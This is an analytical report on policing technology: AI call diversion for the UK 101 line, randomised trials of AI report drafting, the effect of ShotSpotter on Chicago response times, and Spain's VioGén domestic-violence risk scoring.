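Police Professional's *AI system to cut 101 waits by diverting millions of non-police calls* (2026) reports that the government is spending £1.4 million on a larger, national system to redirect people who call 101, the police non-emergency number, about matters that other services should handle. The Home Office estimates that about 4 million of the 20 million calls a year should go to councils, health services or the electricity helpline. The system could save the police work, but much of that work would move to the organisations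 responsible for it.

The risk is that the system will wrongly divert some of the other 16 million calls. If it did so with 1% of them, 160,000 calls a year that needed the police would go elsewhere. The Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* describes the safeguards. The system tells callers how it has interpreted their reason for calling, and they must accept or reject this. It passes doubtful calls to the police, and callers can always ask for a person. These checks should catch many errors, though a frightened caller may not want to tell a machine the real reason for calling.

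### The minutes that officers thought they saved

Nobody has published a randomised trial of language models in control rooms, but there is one for police reports. Draft One, from the American company Axon, drafts a report from an officer's body-camera audio, and the officer then corrects it. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Axon advertised it with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. The figure came from officers' own estimates. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported times from the same department of 8 minutes with the software and 23 without, a cut of 65%.

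In *No man's hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They registered their plan in advance and randomly chose which officers would get Draft One. Officers with the tool wrote their reports no faster than those without it. But in a survey afterwards, 48% of the officers with the tool said it had saved them time.

Officers probably typed less but spent the time saved on checking. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant saving. Their deputy chief pointed out that the software works from sound, so officers must add whatever they saw but did not say aloud.

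In Britain, Hertfordshire's police used a different tool to turn video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into written witness statements. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) evaluated the first version and found that it took 18.5 extra minutes per incident, according to a research summary by Adams that ACLU of Oregon quotes. Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* adds that the statements were harder to read than those written by officers, and that some contained invented details. This was an evaluation of a pilot, not a randomised trial.

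By contrast, *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), written by the developers of another system, reports that officers claimed to save almost 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual time. Manchester's experience is a reason to distrust that number. The paper's evidence on quality is stronger. Experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones had used the software and rated the assisted reports significantly higher on two of six measures, one of them terminology.

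All of these results concern old software. The Manchester trial tested the 2024 version of Draft One, although later papers such as *From Weapons to Events* (2026) date the trial to 2026, the year of the journal volume in which it was published. Language models have improved greatly since 2024 and can now work from video as well as sound, so the trial does not show whether a current product would save time. It does show that officers' impressions of their own speed are unreliable, which a better model will not change.

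Two newer College of Policing projects are under way or recently finished. *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* was due to end in March 2026. The other project gave some sergeants in six forces an AI agent between October 2025 and January 2026 to help them supervise stop and search, and compares them with colleagues who did not have it. One of its stated aims is to reduce the time sergeants spend on supervision. As far as their published plans show, neither project assigns the software at random.

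### How to tell a saving from a skipped check

British researchers have looked for evaluations of this kind and found few. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) identified 58 AI tools that police, courts, prisons or probation services were using or had tried. About a quarter generated text or other content, and the paper names an evaluation for only one of these, Hertfordshire's. Such tools are hard to evaluate partly because many of their tasks have no agreed right answer. For example, two good officers may write quite different summaries of the same interview.

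Errors in such text can cause problems much later in a case. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 risks and 42 ways they could affect a case. For example, if a language model adds a detail to a witness statement, a weak case may look strong enough to charge. In a strong case, the defence may spot the invented detail and use it to discredit an honest witness. Other people may then spend a day in court arguing about a statement that the officer finished ten minutes sooner.

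Both papers come from PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in British criminal justice. In November 2025 the project held a workshop with police chiefs and the Home Office, where participants tried out language models on police tasks. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, the resulting 2026 policy brief by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, advises forces to define success before they buy a tool and to weight errors by the harm they could do, since a transcript that is 95% accurate could be missing a confession or only hesitations. It also advises them to measure effects on workload and on the progress of cases.

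Ogbonna and colleagues advise evaluators to be wary of treating time savings as success, because officers may be accepting the software's output without checking it. Workload may rise at first while officers learn to question the output, and they consider this part of responsible use. They also suggest that the software should make checking easier to do and harder to skip, for instance by giving time-stamped points from a video instead of a smooth narrative.

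The warning about skipped checks is sound, but if saving time may be a bad sign and failing to save it a good one, no timing result can count against a tool. Forces can avoid this problem by measuring errors and hours together. Control rooms could adapt Kent's random check by sending a random sample of calls to a second handler who does not see the software's grade, timing both handlers, and comparing their grades with what later happened to the callers.

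## Chicago: gunshot alerts and slower answers to emergency calls

Until September 2024, Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, in 12 of the city's 22 police districts. The system screens sounds instead of people, but it has the same parts as the tools in the earlier sections. Software classifies each loud noise, a human reviewer filters the results, and police respond to whatever remains. Chicago gave each of these alerts the same priority as a 911 call about a threat to life. The same officers answered both alerts and calls, and economists have estimated how much longer callers waited as a result.

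### From microphone to street search

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, describes how police received and responded to gunshot alerts. When sensors recorded a loud bang, an algorithm checked whether it resembled gunfire. The system calculated the location from the times and angles at which the sound reached several sensors. A reviewer at SoundThinking, the company that sells ShotSpotter, then listened to the recording and discarded fireworks and other false alarms. If the reviewer confirmed gunfire, district police analysts received an alert on their screens and patrol officers on their phones. An analyst reported the alert to the city's emergency communications office, which dispatched officers to the scene. The officers had to search within 25 metres of the marked location for victims, witnesses and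 evidence such as shell casings.

The system took no task away from these officers, though it may have saved some work for 911 call takers. A study cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that calls about gunshots in St. Louis fell by about 30% after the sensors arrived. But police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% overall.

*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) estimates that Chicago dispatchers sent officers to about 70 alerts a day once all 12 districts had sensors. This roughly doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response. About 3.35 officers went to each alert, and they spent an average of 20 minutes at the scene.

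70 alerts × 20 minutes × 3.35 officers ≈ 78 officer-hours a day

Topper and Ferrazares put the total at 75 officer-hours a day. If only one officer had gone to each alert, the total would have been 23. These figures leave out driving time and the work of analysts and dispatchers. Alerts were also more frequent in some years. The inspector general counted 50,176 in the 17 months to May 2021, or about 97 a day, which would have taken 108 officer-hours a day on the same assumptions.

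### How much longer other callers waited

ShotSpotter went live in one district after another between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares used these staggered dates for a difference-in-differences analysis of about 3.6 million Priority 1 calls from 2016 to 2022. Chicago assigns Priority 1 to calls that need an immediate response because of an imminent threat of death, injury or major property damage.

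| Priority 1 calls | Average | Effect of ShotSpotter | Effect on days with more officers | Effect on days with fewer officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from call to dispatch | 4 min 42 s | +64 s | +35 s | +85 s |
| Time from call to arrival | 12 min 51 s | +103 s | +60 s | +138 s |
| Chance of an arrest | 2.5% | −0.23 points | | |

Compared with the averages, dispatch took 23% longer, arrival took 13% longer and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. The fall in arrests came from calls unrelated to guns. Officers were also slightly more likely to report finding nobody at the scene, which is consistent with arriving late.

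These estimates come from the 2024 draft. In the version published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in July 2026, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) reported the effects for calls unrelated to gunfire and put the dispatch delay at 22%. The figures for arrival and arrests stayed at 13% and 9%.

Several results suggest that the alerts caused delays by keeping officers busy. The delays were more than twice as long on days when a district had fewer officers than usual. They were longest in the evening and at night, when most alerts came in, while arrival times between 7 am and 3 pm hardly changed. Police were also slower to respond to less urgent calls that still needed timely attention. For medical emergencies the delay was 69 seconds, which matters because ambulance crews in Chicago wait for the police if a scene may be dangerous.

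Other changes at about the same time could have distorted the study's results. The police opened new analysis centres in the same districts, on average about ten weeks before the sensors went live, and also introduced body cameras. Topper and Ferrazares allowed for both changes and still found delays of similar length. Response times in the districts that got sensors had not been rising before the sensors went live. The estimates became too imprecise to be conclusive only when the researchers left out the ten districts that never had sensors, which removed about half the data.

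The arrival times have a more serious gap, with about 45% missing because officers often fail to tell the dispatcher that they have arrived. They seem to have failed to do so slightly more often after ShotSpotter was introduced. Topper and Ferrazares suspect that the busiest officers skip this step, in which case the true delay would be longer than 103 seconds, but they cannot check. The dispatch times are complete, and the dispatch delay was the same whether or not the arrival time was missing. The evidence for the one-minute delay in dispatch is therefore stronger than the evidence for the further 40 seconds or so on the road.

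### A large delay from a small share of the hours

The delay seems too long to be explained by the time officers spent on alerts. On an average day, a district had about 1,300 officer-hours available and received about six alerts, which together took 6.7 officer-hours, or 0.5% of the time available. Yet Topper and Ferrazares calculate that Chicago would have needed 36% more officers to offset the delay.

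Part of the explanation may be that waiting times climb steeply when officers are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with a single patrol car,

average wait = average job length × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the time that the car is busy. If the car is busy 80% of the time, callers wait four job lengths on average. At 83% they wait 4.9, which is 22% longer. Three percentage points of extra work would then produce a delay like the one in Chicago.

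The 6.7 hours would amount to three percentage points only if the alerts fell on patrols that supply about 220 officer-hours a day, or a sixth of the district's total. This is plausible because dispatchers turn first to the patrol assigned to the area and to rapid-response units, and the alerts cluster at night. But if the work was spread more widely, something else must have caused part of the delay.

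Other figures also suggest that the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which is well supported. Each extra alert in a district lengthened that day's average dispatch time by 6 seconds and its average arrival time by 8. Six alerts would therefore explain 48 of the 103 seconds. Even that may overstate the alerts' effect, because a night with a lot of gunfire probably also brings fights and injuries that keep officers busy. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) points out that in 2024 Chicago had 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month without a matching 911 call, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls.

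*The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* reports that in Detroit, by contrast, police travel time did not change significantly after the city introduced the sensors, even though gunshot-related calls for service rose by 322%. But travel time excludes the wait for a free officer, which accounted for more than half of Chicago's delay.

### What officers found

Officers responding to gunshot alerts seldom found evidence of a gun crime. The inspector general's report covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, of which 41,830 had a recorded outcome. In 4,556 cases, police found evidence of a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome and 9.1% of all alerts.

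Some of the nine in ten alerts that led to no usable evidence may still have been real gunshots. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that someone may fire a gun and pick up the casings, or leave no witness willing to talk. The company puts its false positive rate at 0.5% across all customers, which it attributes to an outside analytics firm. Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody has independently tested the company's accuracy figures. Both percentages could be right, because the company counts an alert as correct if someone fired a gun, while the inspector general looked for evidence that police could use. The inspector general's measure matters more for workload, because officers have to search the area whether the noise was a firework or a shot that left no trace.

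From 2019 to 2022, about 2.2% of the alerts led to an arrest, or roughly 1.5 arrests a day across the city. But if each of the 12 districts had 73 Priority 1 calls a day, the citywide average for a district, the lower chance of an arrest on those calls would mean about two fewer arrests a day across all 12. The alerts may therefore have prevented about as many arrests as they produced. An arrest for a shooting may matter more than one for a fight, but Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in total gun arrests, solved gun crimes or gun victims.

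The alerts also burdened people who happened to be nearby. The inspector general matched 1,056 alerts to at least one documented stop, and officers stopped 1,740 people in total. They patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The true number of stops is probably higher because the records are poor.

Some officers also used the number of past alerts as a reason to suspect people. The inspector general read 72 other stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, and ten of them cited the frequency of alerts in the area. In another such report, a man crossing the street raised his middle finger at passing officers, who then noticed a heavy object in his hooded top. They cited the many alerts nearby as a reason to think it might be a gun and searched him, but found no weapon.

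WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) reports that the city agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit that accused police of using gunshot alerts as a pretext for stops and searches. In March 2021 an officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo. Mayor Brandon Johnson blamed the system for the death, though officers also know little about what they will find when they answer 911 calls about gunfire.

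### Faster help after a shooting

ShotSpotter's supporters care most about how quickly police reach the scene of gunfire, and research partly supports them. Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, used GPS records from patrol cars to compare police responses to alerts with responses to 911 calls about shots. In Chicago, officers stopped at the scene after 74% of alerts and 61% of calls. After alerts, they parked 26 metres from the reported location instead of 31 and arrived about ten seconds sooner.

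The ten seconds cover only the last 500 metres of the drive. A larger gain may come earlier, because a sensor can report a shot before anyone calls 911. *Gunshot Detection Technology Time Savings and Spatial Precision* (Piza, Hatten and colleagues, 2023) found that alerts in Kansas City saved time compared with the first 911 call about the same gunfire. SoundThinking puts the average gain in that research at 93 seconds. But Piza and colleagues also warn that the extra work may cancel out the time saved.

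Chicago's police reported a bigger advantage. According to police figures for the previous six years, reported by WBEZ (2024), officers took an average of 8 minutes 6 seconds to respond to an alert with no 911 call, more than two minutes less than when someone had also called. South Side Weekly found that the gap had shrunk to 70 seconds by early 2024 and that the police had relied on arrival times logged by officers. It contrasted the police figures with the ten-second advantage in the GPS study. The comparison is a little unfair because the GPS study did not measure the time before a car came near the scene, but the logged times are also unreliable.

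Many members of Chicago's city council think the strongest argument for gunshot alerts is that they can detect gunfire nobody reports. Research in Washington found that only about 12% of gunfire led to a 911 call. Peter Chico, a council member and former police officer, asked WTTW News, "What about when there are no calls?" SoundThinking claims that in the 17 months the inspector general studied, its system alerted Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. That would be a substantial benefit if true. But McDevitt (2026) reports in *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call* that, in data the police and the company gave the council in 2024, officers did not help victims, recover guns or make arrests at higher rates after alerts without a 911 call than after alerts with one.

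SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* also cites an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year. The Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of police district boundaries. After the system went live, the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower where there were sensors, compared with an overall rate of 17%. Multiplying that difference by the 2,124 shootings in those areas in 2023 gives 85 lives.

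The researchers estimate only about a three-in-four chance that the system saves lives on that scale, and WTTW News reports that the city never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics. A benefit of that size could still outweigh the harm from a minute's delay to thousands of other calls, but it could also be smaller, because some of those calls were medical emergencies too. No study has measured both effects. Topper and Ferrazares decline to recommend for or against ShotSpotter for much the same reason.

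### After the sensors went off

Chicago switched off the sensors in September 2024, against the wishes of most of the council. This gave researchers a chance to test the finding in reverse. If alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, response times should have improved in the areas that lost the sensors.

In May 2026 the sociologist Rob Vargas published the UChicago Justice Project's analysis, *Chicago After Shotspotter*. It covers Priority 1 calls that were not about gunshots and compares police beats, the small patrol areas within a district. The table shows how many minutes faster the police responded after the shutdown. SoundThinking calculated the 2.04-minute figure from the project's data.

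| Periods compared | Beats that had sensors | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and six months after the shutdown | 4.22 | 2.04 | 2.18 |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The shutdown can explain at most about half of the first figure, because response times also improved by about two minutes in beats that had never had sensors. News reports and the mayor focused on the first figure, usually rounded to 4.2 minutes.

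SoundThinking objects that the first comparison sets spring and summer against autumn and winter. City Journal makes the same point and adds that emergency calls fall in cold weather, probably most in the high-crime areas that had sensors. The objection is sound, but the second comparison largely avoids the problem because it uses the same months of two years. There the extra improvement shrinks to 1.26 minutes (about 76 seconds), which is not far from the 103-second delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors arrived.

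The timing in the company's monthly figures also fits poorly with the idea that alerts slowed responses to other calls. In May and June 2024 the police took 1.8 minutes longer to respond in beats with sensors than in other beats. By July and August the gap had closed, although the sensors were still on. Responses in the sensor beats did not become clearly faster than elsewhere until December, three months after the shutdown, when the difference was 2.5 minutes. Officers freed from alerts should have been available to other callers at once. The weather does not explain the pattern well either, since the gap disappeared in the hottest months.

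SoundThinking also calls the comparison group invalid because the beats without sensors include much safer neighbourhoods. That difference matters less because the comparison requires similar trends in response times, not similar levels of crime. But Vargas did not show that the trends would have been similar without the sensors, and the analysis gives no margin of error.

The company's other complaint is that Vargas left out calls about gunshots. Vargas told WTTW News that police data did not always separate alerts from 911 calls. Leaving those calls out makes sense for a study of whether other callers get faster help. But the analysis then cannot show whether shooting victims now wait longer, which many aldermen want to know.

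Vargas does not claim to have proved that the shutdown caused the improvement. He told aldermen, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers," according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reports that he promised a causal analysis, with data and code, for August 2026. Vargas also complained to the aldermen that SoundThinking owns the sensor data under its contract with the city, so outsiders cannot check the company's claims.

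In the beats that had sensors, homicides fell by 32% and violent crime by 11% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, despite some predictions that the shutdown would bring a wave of violence. Murders were falling across the country too, so these figures rule out a disaster, but the sensors could still have had a modest benefit that the figures don't show.

By June 2026 the city had not chosen a replacement. WTTW News reports that the city wants a system that covers all of Chicago and locates incidents within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. With sensors in the other ten districts, officers would have more alerts to answer, and better accuracy would not shorten their searches when a real shot left no trace. The city could limit the delays to other callers by sending fewer officers to each alert, or by giving alerts without a 911 call a lower priority when few officers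 are free. But the system's supporters value alerts without a 911 call most, because there may be a victim at the scene and nobody has called for help.

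## Spain: police risk scores for women who report domestic violence

Police in most of Spain use software called VioGén to give a risk score to every woman who reports violence by a male partner or former partner. The score determines how closely they protect her and how soon an officer must assess her again. VioGén has been in use since 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police forces and systems. A low score means less protection but does not close the case, whereas Kent's tool could close one.

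### From 35 questions to a risk level

An officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, including whether the man used a weapon, threatened suicide or showed extreme jealousy, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave. Officers are supposed to check her answers against witnesses, documents and police records. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), making a report takes at least a couple of hours.

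As in Kent's tool, each indicator present adds a weight to the score, and indicators more closely linked to repeat violence in past cases have larger weights. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, gives the thresholds for an earlier version of the form. A score up to 9.4 meant negligible risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and above 45.3 extreme. The developers fitted and tested that version on 3,907 cases from late 2015, which they followed for five to seven months.

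AlgorithmWatch reports that the developers measured the system's accuracy at between 0.66 and 0.80. This means that when a woman whose partner attacks her again is compared with one whose partner does not, the first has the higher score 66 to 80% of the time. Since 2019 the police have also used a separate calculation to check for signs that the man might kill. It can raise the woman's risk level, and it alerts judges and prosecutors to cases the police call "of special relevance".

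The developers chose the thresholds to leave few dangerous cases at the bottom level, put most serious cases at medium or above, and match the number of cases at each level to the resources available for protection. The thresholds therefore ration protection as well as describe danger. They do not move with the budget, however. The number of women at medium risk or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021 and 17,000 in November 2026, which a fixed quota would not have allowed. Eticas therefore goes too far in concluding that the system gives out only as many extreme scores as the police can afford, so that budget cuts directly reduce women's protection.

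### The work that each level creates

A woman rated at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock. A woman at high risk may get a police escort, patrols near her home and monitoring of the man's movements, while a woman at low risk mostly gets follow-up calls. The police must also reassess every active case by a deadline set for each risk level in the interior ministry's current protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

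Europa Press' *VioGén registra 106.553 casos activos por violencia de género* (2026) gives the total number of active cases at the end of November 2026, and Región Digital's *Extremadura registra 3.046 casos activos por violencia de género* (2026) breaks that total down by risk level. The last column below is an estimate that assumes that officers always wait until the deadline and that the number of cases stays the same.

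| Risk level | Reassessment due within | Active cases | Reassessments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours | 22 | 2,700 |
| High | 7 days | 937 | 49,000 |
| Medium | 30 days | 16,115 | 196,000 |
| Low | 60 days with a court order in force, 90 without | 89,479 | 363,000 to 544,000 |

Police carry out between 610,000 and 790,000 reassessments a year in total. If each took an hour, they would occupy about 360 to 470 full-time officers. Most of this work goes on low-risk women because there are so many of them, even though each takes little time. Guarding a woman at extreme risk with one officer at a time takes 168 hours a week, the working week of four or five officers. Her risk level therefore affects a local unit's workload far more than the time spent on the form does.

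The police never had the staff to check every woman weekly, which would take about 5.6 million reassessments a year. Sorting the cases avoids a great deal of work only in comparison with that hypothetical, in which every woman is treated as high risk. Before VioGén, officers assessed risk informally, from their own experience. The software replaced this with a form and a schedule of repeat assessments, and by January 2025 the police had completed more than 7.1 million of them. Nobody has published a comparison of the hours police spent before and after its introduction.

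Staffing figures are incomplete. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad counts 31,352 police users of the system, but Eticas reports that only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers then involved in monitoring specialised in gender violence. There were 69,469 active cases in 2021, or about 35 for each specialist, and the number of active cases has since risen by 53%. A police union told The New York Times in 2024 that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 victims.

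### What the 2025 overhaul changed

The new platform, VioGén-2, came into use in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The government announced the overhaul in January 2025, and the protocol took effect in mid-2025. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that police must now enter more information about each woman, that agencies can share data more easily and that some women receive a personal protection plan.

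The overhaul also abolished the "negligible" risk level. Victims' groups had long argued that no woman who reports a violent partner is free of risk, because the report itself may provoke him. The reassessment schedule changed less than the labels. Police previously had to reassess women at negligible risk within 90 days and women at low risk within 60. They now have up to 60 days to reassess a low-risk woman if a court order is in force, and up to 90 if not. As a result, some women who would once have been rated negligible are reassessed sooner, while low-risk women without a court order may wait a month longer than before.

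The share of women in the lowest category has hardly changed either. About 85% of active cases were at negligible or low risk in November 2024, and 84% were at low risk two years later. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas*, reports 14,046 cases of special relevance in August 2026, 17.2% more than a year earlier. The increase could reflect better detection, more dangerous men or cases that stay open longer. Police also had about 4,600 "supervised" cases, which are complex cases they monitor for a time before closing.

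None of these counts measures whether fewer women are attacked again under the new version. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, reports that eight women had restraining orders when they were killed. The authorities had already recognised a danger in these cases, so a better score might not have helped.

### Why 55 of 98 is not an error rate

According to interior ministry figures reported by The New York Times, about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score later reported further harm. If the same rates applied to the roughly 76,000 women at these two levels in 2024, between 6,000 and 11,000 of them would report another incident. The number harmed again would be higher, because some women do not go back to the police.

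The newspaper also read judicial reports on 98 women killed by partners or former partners after VioGén had scored them. The tool had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Most women are rated at those two levels, so many of the killings would occur there even if the score worked well.

Of the 98 women killed, 55 were at the two lowest risk levels. Those levels held 83% of active cases in 2024, so if the score had no connection with killings, we would expect about 81 of the women to come from them. On that basis, a woman at medium risk or above was about four times as likely to be killed as one at the lower levels. But the killings go back more than a decade, and in 2015 the lower levels held 94% of cases. With that share, the ratio would be about 13.

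Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers in Valencia, give the case totals needed to calculate killing rates at each risk level for 2013 to 2015. Out of every 10,000 cases, about 1 ended in a killing at negligible risk, 2 at low risk, 5 at medium risk and 32 at high risk. Even at high risk, 99.7% of cases did not end in a killing. The rate still rose clearly with the risk level, although extra protection for high-risk women may have prevented some killings and narrowed the gap.

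This low base rate limits what any prediction can achieve. Martínez Garay and colleagues calculate that about 16 women a year are killed after reporting their partner, and that the separate homicide calculation might identify 13 of them at best, while marking about 11,000 cases. Giving all those women more protection is reasonable if the police have enough staff. Jailing all the men before trial would mean locking up about 846 for each killing prevented, which the researchers consider clearly disproportionate. The true ratio may be worse, because 11,000 is the number of cases open at one time, while the killings are spread over a year.

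Most women killed by partners or former partners never received a score. The New York Times counted 990 such killings since 2007, and police had assessed only 247 of the women with VioGén.

### A judge and a negligible score

Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old who lived near Seville, went to the police in 2016 after her husband punched her in the face, choked her and threw objects, including a ladle that hit their three-year-old child. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and her VioGén score was "negligible risk". The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their children.

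In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her. The New York Times attributes the negligible rating to VioGén. But del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a ruling of September 2020, apparently in the same case, according to which the algorithm rated the risk as low and officers reduced it to negligible without further enquiries. If that account is right, the human review made the assessment worse. Today's protocol allows officers to raise the level but not lower it.

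Either way, the judge used a score designed for allocating police protection as evidence in deciding whether to restrain the husband. The two decisions need different thresholds, because even a modest risk may justify an order keeping a violent man away from his wife, but the police cannot guard everyone at modest risk.

AlgorithmWatch describes a woman in Castellón who asked a judge in 2018 to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because of a low risk rating, and seven months later the father killed both girls. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a judge in Malaga says the score is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes grants orders to women with negligible or low scores. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how the score influences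 courts or police.

### The defence: regular checks and fewer repeat attacks

Officers value VioGén partly because it helps them keep track of cases after the first report. Isabel Espejo heads a specialist police unit in Malaga that receives about ten reports a day. She told the BBC that VioGén helps her team follow each woman's case precisely. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, argues that the form also helps young, inexperienced officers who meet a victim late at night.

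A high score can save a life. Ángeles Carmona, who led the Spanish judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville who had to wear an electronic wristband because of his high score. Police saw its signal moving quickly towards the woman's home and broke in as he was suffocating her with a pillow.

Repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, according to the ministry, which calls VioGén's contribution an "incontestable fact". Regular police contact may well explain part of a fall that large, but a comparison over time cannot show how much, because Spain changed other policies against gender violence over the same years. The number of active cases has also doubled since 2015, and if women now report less severe cases than before, the share with repeat attacks would fall even without better protection.

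Researchers cited by Eticas point out that police cannot leave some women unprotected to create a control group. An evaluation could instead compare women just above and just below the threshold for medium risk, as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants in Virginia. If those above it suffered fewer repeat attacks, their extra protection and earlier checks would be the likely reason. The ministry has the scores needed to do this. The comparison would reveal little about killings because they are too rare, but there should be enough repeat attacks to measure.

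### An audit without the data

Eticas asked the ministry for information in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit. The ministry did not take up the offer, so Eticas relied on public records of killings, interviews with 31 women and a survey of seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women reported problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had not been told their risk level. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another waited 12 hours for a different shift because the first officer had called her a liar.

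These accounts show how wrong answers can enter the form before the software calculates anything. A woman who may just have been beaten also does part of the data collection. But Eticas found its interviewees through a network of survivors and acknowledges that they do not represent all women in the system.

Its statistical findings are weaker. The public records covered 126 women who had reported their partners before being killed, and 71 of them had received no protection order. Eticas counts these 71 as false negatives of VioGén. However, judges grant protection orders, and the Malaga judge's account shows that they may depart from the score.

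Eticas also claims that the system consistently gave lower scores to women without children. Its data again show protection orders rather than scores. Of the 21 women without children, 6 had received an order, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Women with and without children under 18 received orders at almost the same rate.

Juan José López Ossorio, the ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, told the BBC that nobody can interpret the system without its data. That is a fair criticism of the audit's numbers, but the ministry is responsible for the lack of data. He fears that an outside audit could endanger women whose cases are on record, but letting researchers work on anonymised records inside the ministry would greatly reduce that danger.

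Martínez Garay and colleagues met the same problem when they asked whether VioGén gives too little protection to women born abroad. These women are overrepresented at the lowest risk levels. The ministry attributes this to their reporting fewer new attacks after the first complaint, but they may be less willing to return to the police. From 2015 to 2021, the number of women killed after an earlier report, relative to population, was about five times as high for foreign-born women as for Spanish-born women. That is worrying, but foreign-born women also suffer and report more violence. A fair test would compare how often foreign-born and Spanish-born women were killed after reporting violence and being assigned the same risk level.

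### The Basque checklist

The Basque police have used a simpler tool, the EPV, since 2009. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) explains that the force adopted it because it had too few officers able to assess the risk of severe violence and wanted to ease their workload. Clinical psychologists reduced 58 questions to 20 after comparing 269 severe cases with 812 less severe ones. The police send the score to a judge with the rest of the file.

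The developers published their results, so outsiders could calculate the errors:

| Threshold | Severe cases flagged | Severe cases missed | Less severe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 129 (48%) | 140 (52%) | 151 (19%) |
| 8 points | about 175 (65%) | about 94 (35%) | about 284 (35%) |

The developers chose a threshold of 10 points as a reasonable balance. Lowering it to 8 would find about 46 more severe cases and add about 133 false positives, or roughly three for each additional severe case. Valdivia and colleagues argue that missing a severe case is much worse than wrongly flagging a milder one, which supports the lower threshold. But a force that adopted the tool because it was short of experts might struggle to handle 64% more flags.

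The 52% miss rate comes from cases that police had sorted by the violence already committed, so it does not show how many men went on to kill or seriously injure someone. The rate is for the original scoring, which the developers revised in 2010.

The checklist left judges to supply some of the expertise it lacked, and some judges have only an hour to decide. Valdivia and colleagues describe a woman whose former husband stalked her and her daughter. The tool rated the risk as low because its questions did not cover stalking, but the judge recognised the danger. A Basque judge told them that he had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what a score was based on. Defence lawyers could also tell the court that the police considered the risk low.

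### Why officers keep the score

Spanish officials told The New York Times that officers accept the VioGén level about 95% of the time. The same figure appears in a 2014 study, which critics often cite as proof of automation bias. The figure is less informative than it seems, because an officer who thought every woman was at negligible or low risk would still have agreed with the software's broad judgement in 83% of active cases in 2024.

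Officers may also disagree with the score more often than recorded overrides show. They enter the answers themselves, and the protocol lets them repeat the form before they send the final version to court, within 72 hours. This allows them to correct mistakes and add evidence. But an officer who dislikes the result could also change a doubtful answer, as one did with Virginia's bail score, and the system would record no override.

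High agreement could mean that the scores are accurate, that officers defer to them or that officers have no time to question them. Eticas cites research from 2020 suggesting that police relied more on the automatic risk level when the pandemic increased their workload, so lack of time may explain at least part of the agreement. Officers may also accept a low level because raising it would commit their unit to protection it cannot easily provide, and because they can partly blame the software if the level proves too low.

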